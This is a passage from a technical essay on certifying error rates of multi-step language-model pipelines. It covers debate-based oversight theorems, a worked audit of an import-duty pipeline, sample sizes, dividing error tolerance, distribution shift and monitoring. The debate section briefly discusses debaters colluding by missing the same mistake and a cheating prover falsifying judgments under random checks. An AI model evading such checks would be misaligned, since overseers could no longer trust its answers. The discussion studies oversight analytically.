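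The estimator is "efficient" only in a theoretical sense. In the majority example, the bound on its size is about 2 × 10^13 queries to the prover for each bit of the question, not counting an unspecified constant. A trained estimator may need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show that.

A July 2026 revision also corrected an error in the original main theorem, whose definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Barnes praised the formal work in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about the first version. But she didn't think the work should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up a task. Her caution still seems right, because nobody has shown how often real arguments are stable enough.

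### Assumptions that still need testing

The debate papers prove theorems and report no experiments with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which debates between language models helped judges reach more accurate answers on standard datasets. Those results are encouraging, but the studies don't test whether current models meet the theorems' conditions.

One such condition is that ordinary training finds good strategies, since the proofs show only that they exist. Chen, Kalai and Xi also question whether two debaters would be equally able and whether one of them would be truthful. Two copies of the same model could miss the same mistake, so neither would object to it. This matters most after training, when the 2023 protocol accepts an answer without human review if the opponent doesn't object.

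Their alternative uses a single prover but requires the final result to stay the same when a small share of the human judgments are wrong. If errors in 1 percent of the judgments can't change the result, a cheating prover has to falsify more than 1 percent to change it, and 461 random checks would catch this 99 percent of the time. The full protocol also makes the prover commit to its answers in advance, because random checks alone aren't enough when later questions depend on earlier answers. A chain that fails after one wrong judgment doesn't meet the condition, and whether redundancy could make realistic tasks robust enough is still untested.

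The 2023 protocol also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately and that those judgments are sound. The model allows for random disagreement among raters but not for a mistake that most of them share. If most people misread a contract clause in the same way, a debater wins by defending the misreading.

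## Auditing a claimed guarantee

Suppose a company sells a system that calculates the import duty on a shipment from its invoice and packing list. The system is a pipeline of ten parts, which read the documents, find a tariff code for each item, convert currencies, look up rates and add up the duty. The company claims that the pipeline errs on at most 1 percent of problems, with 95 percent confidence. An importer who wants to rely on this claim should ask the company five questions.

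### Five questions for the seller

The importer should ask for the written definition of a wrong answer and the validators' code, both dated before the tests began. The validator for tariff codes might compare only the first six digits, for example, although the duty rate can depend on later ones. A customs specialist can find such gaps by recalculating the duty for a random sample of answers that the validators accepted. Human labels can miss errors too. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents CROP, a method that keeps the opening steps of a reasoning chain and cuts the chain off at the first step that looks too risky. Its guarantee limits how often the kept steps contain an error that the annotators marked, so it doesn't cover errors they overlooked.

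The company should have a sampling record that shows which distribution the test problems came from, including the source of the test shipments, their dates and any exclusions. If the company left out the 4 percent of shipments with handwritten invoices, the pipeline could get all of those wrong without contradicting the claim. The error rate over all shipments could then be almost 5 percent. The importer can check for such gaps by comparing the record with a random sample of its own recent shipments.

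The third question is how the company chose its test shipments, because the 95 percent should refer to that random draw. The sampling script will show this. If the company picked 40 importers at random and took 500 shipments from each, it made 40 independent draws, not 20,000. The importer can also check whether the failures cluster in a few firms.

CROP's guarantee, like the conformal guarantee for factual claims, has no separate confidence level. Its rule can accept a 1 percent target after 99 calibration problems without a failure. Claiming 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 299 problems without a failure.

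Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set aside half the error tolerance, here 0.5 percent, for a faulty decomposition. The importer should ask for the proof that the decomposition is correct, or for the name and reasoning of the expert who approved the division into parts. If the company has only an engineer's flow chart, the 0.5 percent is a guess. For example, if no part checks whether a trade agreement lowers the rate, all ten parts can be correct and the duty can still be too high. To test for this, a specialist can check the final duty on shipments that passed every validator.

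The last step is to check which data the company reused. A log of every test run, with the pipeline version and the shipments used, should show this. If engineers studied the failures and then tested their repairs on the same shipments, the original proof no longer covers the result. The best test uses a fresh sample, drawn after the company has frozen the pipeline.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, study cascades in which a cheap model answers questions where its confidence is high and passes the rest to more expensive models. They use one dataset to build candidate settings, a second to choose among them, and further separate sets to certify the choice.

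### Testing the parts or the whole

With up to 100 proposals for each of the ten parts, the bottom-up version of PAC-reasoning needs

(2 × 10 / 0.01) × ln(100 × 10 / 0.05) ≈ 19,807

sampled shipments to support the company's claim. An end-to-end test of the finished pipeline needs only 299 without an error, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05.

The larger number comes from allowing for up to 1,000 proposals and dividing the tolerance among the parts. Neither step is necessary once the pipeline is frozen, even if the tester can check only the parts. The tester can run the whole pipeline on new shipments and count a failure whenever any validator rejects its part's output. If there are no failures in 598 shipments, then at most 0.5 percent of shipments have a faulty part, with 95 percent confidence. The other 0.5 percent is still reserved for the decomposition.

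| Test | What someone must be able to check | Shipments | Checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each part during the search | Every part, and the decomposition | 19,807 | 198,070 for the ten accepted parts |
| All parts of the frozen pipeline | Every part, and the decomposition | 598 | 5,980 |
| Final answers of the frozen pipeline | The final answer | 299 | 299 |

The end-to-end test also covers the decomposition, because a missing rule leads to a wrong final duty. A specialist would need 598 checks, twice as many as the end-to-end test, to show that the decomposition fails on at most 0.5 percent of shipments.

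A good pipeline can still fail the end-to-end test. One with a true error rate of 0.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 shipments without an error. A test of about 1,940 shipments that allows up to 12 errors gives the same confidence, and the same pipeline would pass it about 80 percent of the time.

Suppose the importer chooses the shorter test, and the specialist finds one wrong duty among the 299, caused by the missing trade-agreement rule. The exact 95 percent bound is then 1.6 percent, so the test doesn't support the company's claim. A test planned from the start to allow one error would need 473 shipments. If the importer extends the sample to 473 only after seeing the error, the chance of approving a pipeline with an error rate just above 1 percent rises from 5 to 7.6 percent. If the company adds the missing rule, the importer needs a new sample to test the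 repaired pipeline.

Splitting the problem is therefore worthwhile when someone can check the parts but not the final answers, or when finding a working pipeline would take too long without checks on each step. In the second case, the end-to-end test provides the guarantee, so the step checks can use far fewer than 19,807 shipments.

### Dividing the error tolerance unevenly

If the parts do need separate guarantees, splitting the tolerance equally can waste money. In the example, each part gets 0.05 percent. Suppose nine of the validators cost 1 cent per check and the tenth, which checks tariff codes, costs $1 because a person does it. Testing each of the ten accepted parts on 19,807 shipments would cost about $21,600 in total.

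The number of tests a part needs is proportional to 1/ε_i, where ε_i is its share of the tolerance. If each test costs c_i, the total cost is proportional to the sum of c_i/ε_i. For a fixed total tolerance, this sum is smallest when each ε_i is proportional to the square root of c_i. The tariff part therefore gets ten times the tolerance of each other part, 0.26 percent versus 0.026 percent. It needs 3,764 tests, and the others need 37,634 each. The total cost is about $7,150, a third of the original.

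The difficulty of each part also matters. If the tariff part is a language model that errs on 0.2 percent of shipments, no amount of testing can correctly certify that its error rate is at most 0.05 percent. It might be allowed 0.4 percent, which leaves about 0.011 percent for each of the other nine parts. Each of those would have to pass about 89,000 tests, which is feasible if they are exact code and the checks are automatic.

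A hard part should have a tolerance well above its actual error rate. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many examples a system needs for an 80 percent chance of certifying, with 95 percent confidence, that at most 10 percent of its accepted outputs are wrong. If the true error rate is 5 percent, certifying one group of outputs takes 179 examples, and certifying 50 groups at once takes 450 per group. If the true rate is 9 percent, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407. Narrowing the margin therefore increases the number of examples needed per group far more than adding groups does.

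For chains of similar steps, a simpler rule is to divide the allowed failure probability among subproblems in proportion to their number of steps. Liu and colleagues do this in a version of their retry bound for tasks with several subproblems. A subproblem with 90 of a task's 100 steps gets 90 percent of the allowed failure probability. Every step then has the same target, so the same limit on retries works throughout.

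Sun, Wang and colleagues divide a total error tolerance among the models in a cascade. If a model accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets 2 of them wrong, its error rate is 20 percent, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the error rate of the whole system. These contributions add up exactly because at most one model accepts each question. Separate limits also show which model is responsible when the system fails certification. On three benchmarks, dividing the tolerance based on cost gave 11 to 47 percent more accuracy per unit of cost than dividing it equally. However, the total tolerance was 45 percent, so this comparison isn't evidence that the method works at strict tolerances.

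### When the problems change

The importer's test covers the shipments it sampled from. If the mix of shipments changes, two bounds limit how much the error can rise.

Let τ be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. The probability of any set of problems, including the set that the pipeline gets wrong, can rise by at most τ, so the error can rise from ε to at most ε + τ. If no problem becomes more than B times as likely, the error is also at most Bε.

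For example, suppose electronics rise from 2 to 12 percent of shipments, while the mix within electronics and within other goods stays the same. Then τ is 10 percentage points and B is 6. If the original error is 1 percent, the first bound is 11 percent and the second is 6 percent. The error reaches 6 percent if all the mistakes are in electronics, which would require mistakes on half of the electronics shipments. If the old distribution had no electronics, there would be no finite B and only the first bound would apply.

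Here the importer can count the shipments in each category. With open-ended questions, almost every problem is unique, so two samples from the same distribution may have no problem in common. The importer could train a classifier to tell old problems from new ones. If it labels 30 percent of new problems and 10 percent of old ones as new, τ is at least 20 percentage points, apart from sampling error. But a better classifier might find a larger difference, so this method gives no upper limit on τ. B is even harder to estimate, because it can depend on a kind of problem so rare that it never appeared in the old sample.

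The error may also rise by much less than τ, since only changes that affect the problems the pipeline gets wrong matter. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) replaces τ with a smaller quantity based on this, but measuring it requires problems from the new distribution with known answers. Anyone who has such problems can test the pipeline on them directly.

If someone knows how much more likely each problem has become, they can correct for the change by reweighting the old test results. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a bound for this method and notes that large weights may require larger samples. In the importer's case, a sample of 299 from the old distribution would include only about six shipments of electronics, each counting six times as much as before.

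For free text, the weights are estimates. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates them from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a prompt's meaning. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the coverage of standard conformal prediction fell below the guaranteed level when the domain changed, and the weighted version did better. But embeddings can miss changes that matter, such as a new tariff law that changes the right answer for an identical invoice.

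### Calibrated guarantees that failed

Cheung and colleagues trained and calibrated CROP on arithmetic problems with a target of 5 percent, then applied it to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The share of chains with an error in the kept steps rose to 14.8 percent. When they trained and calibrated on GSM8K and applied CROP to arithmetic, the share was 5.1 percent. This was close to the target, but the theory did not guarantee it.

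In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested thresholds for declining to answer on tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions. When the system moved to a different dataset, the error rate among its answers exceeded the 10 percent target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold during use still left 14 of 16 cases above the target at every adjustment speed.

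On the new datasets, the models were wrong on 40 to 84 percent of inputs, so the system had to decline often. If the overall error rate is μ and at most a share α of the answers given may be wrong, the system has to decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the problems, even if it declines only those it would get wrong. When μ is 40 percent and α is 10 percent, that minimum is 33 percent. For the importer, if errors rise to 6 percent and the target stays at 1 percent, the pipeline has to decline at least 5 percent of shipments.

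Adjustment seemed to help when the data changed gradually. In tests that split the data by date or source document, a fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 settings and an adjusted one in 1. But Kotte's rule, as printed, raises the threshold when errors are rare and lowers it when they are common. This is backwards for a system that answers when its score is above the threshold, so someone should check the improvement against the code.

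Thresholds for PAC-efficient reasoning have the same weakness. In *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning*, a fixed threshold calibrated on earlier, easier questions exceeded its 5 percent tolerance as the questions got harder. B-PAC, which recalibrates during use, stayed within that tolerance. Its theorem for changing data limits the average loss over the questions so far, so a long run of easy questions could hide a recent rise in errors. The paper also recommends the faster version because it worked in tests, although its proof assumes that the questions don't change.

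A guarantee can fail if the model's settings change after calibration, even if the problems stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight language models while varying the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Across 12 configurations and four benchmarks, tests that used the same settings for calibration and deployment could substantially overstate how well the guarantee held in use. The importer's contract should therefore list these settings and require a new test if the company changes them.

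Some thresholds transfer between datasets. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks medical summaries for omissions, kept its error rate within its 15 percent tolerance in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5 percent in the other. Its error rates on the original datasets were well below 15 percent, which left room for them to rise. Such a margin helps, but nobody can know in advance whether it is large enough.

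### Monitoring and recalibration

The most direct way to monitor the pipeline is to have the specialist check random shipments every month. Suppose the importer has 299 checked a month and raises an alarm if seven or more have errors. If the true error rate is 1 percent, a false alarm happens in about 3 percent of months. If the rate doubles to 2 percent, the alarm goes off in only about 40 percent of months, and if it triples, in about 80 percent. Small changes may therefore go unnoticed for months.

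If the pipeline can decline shipments, the monthly sample should include the declined ones too. Kotte proves that if the data can change arbitrarily, a system that learns about errors only in the answers it gives can't guarantee a limit on those errors unless it stops answering. For example, a system that has become more cautious gets no evidence about whether the problems it now declines have become safe to answer. A monitor that also learned the right answers to declined problems met the target in all 16 of the cases above. Kiyani and colleagues' random strong checks serve a similar purpose for rejected responses.

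An auditor can spot some warning signs without knowing the correct answers. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) studies a system that lists every plausible label for a piece of network traffic. With its 10 percent target, the list should be empty at most 10 percent of the time. When the researchers moved the system to other datasets, the list was empty for 96 to 100 percent of inputs. Checking for empty lists is quick and easy, but it works only if the model becomes less confident. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes familiar-looking questions that models answer wrongly with high confidence, and finding those errors requires checking the answers.

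After an alarm, *SHIFT-JEV* switches to the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on ordinary data and the other on examples of changed data. This is a sensible temporary measure, but according to the paper, no guarantee is possible for kinds of change not included in those examples.

Keeping a strict threshold permanently can make a system useless. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a system calibrated on hard examples declined every easy one. When calibrated on easy examples instead, it answered all of them with an error rate of 0.8 percent. The importer should therefore draw a new sample from current shipments and repeat the test.

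With the evidence it has now, the importer can replace the company's claim with this one:

> With 95 percent confidence, version 4 of the pipeline, run with the model and settings in the test record, calculates the wrong duty on at most 1.6 percent of shipments like those the importer received from July to September 2026. A duty is wrong if it differs by more than $1 from a customs specialist's calculation. The importer drew 299 of these shipments at random after the company froze this version, and the specialist found one wrong duty among them. The 95 percent confidence refers to that random draw. The 1.6 percent limit applies to the average over all shipments, so the error rate for a particular kind of goods may be much higher. This limit doesn't cover shipments after September, for which the importer relies on monthly checks.
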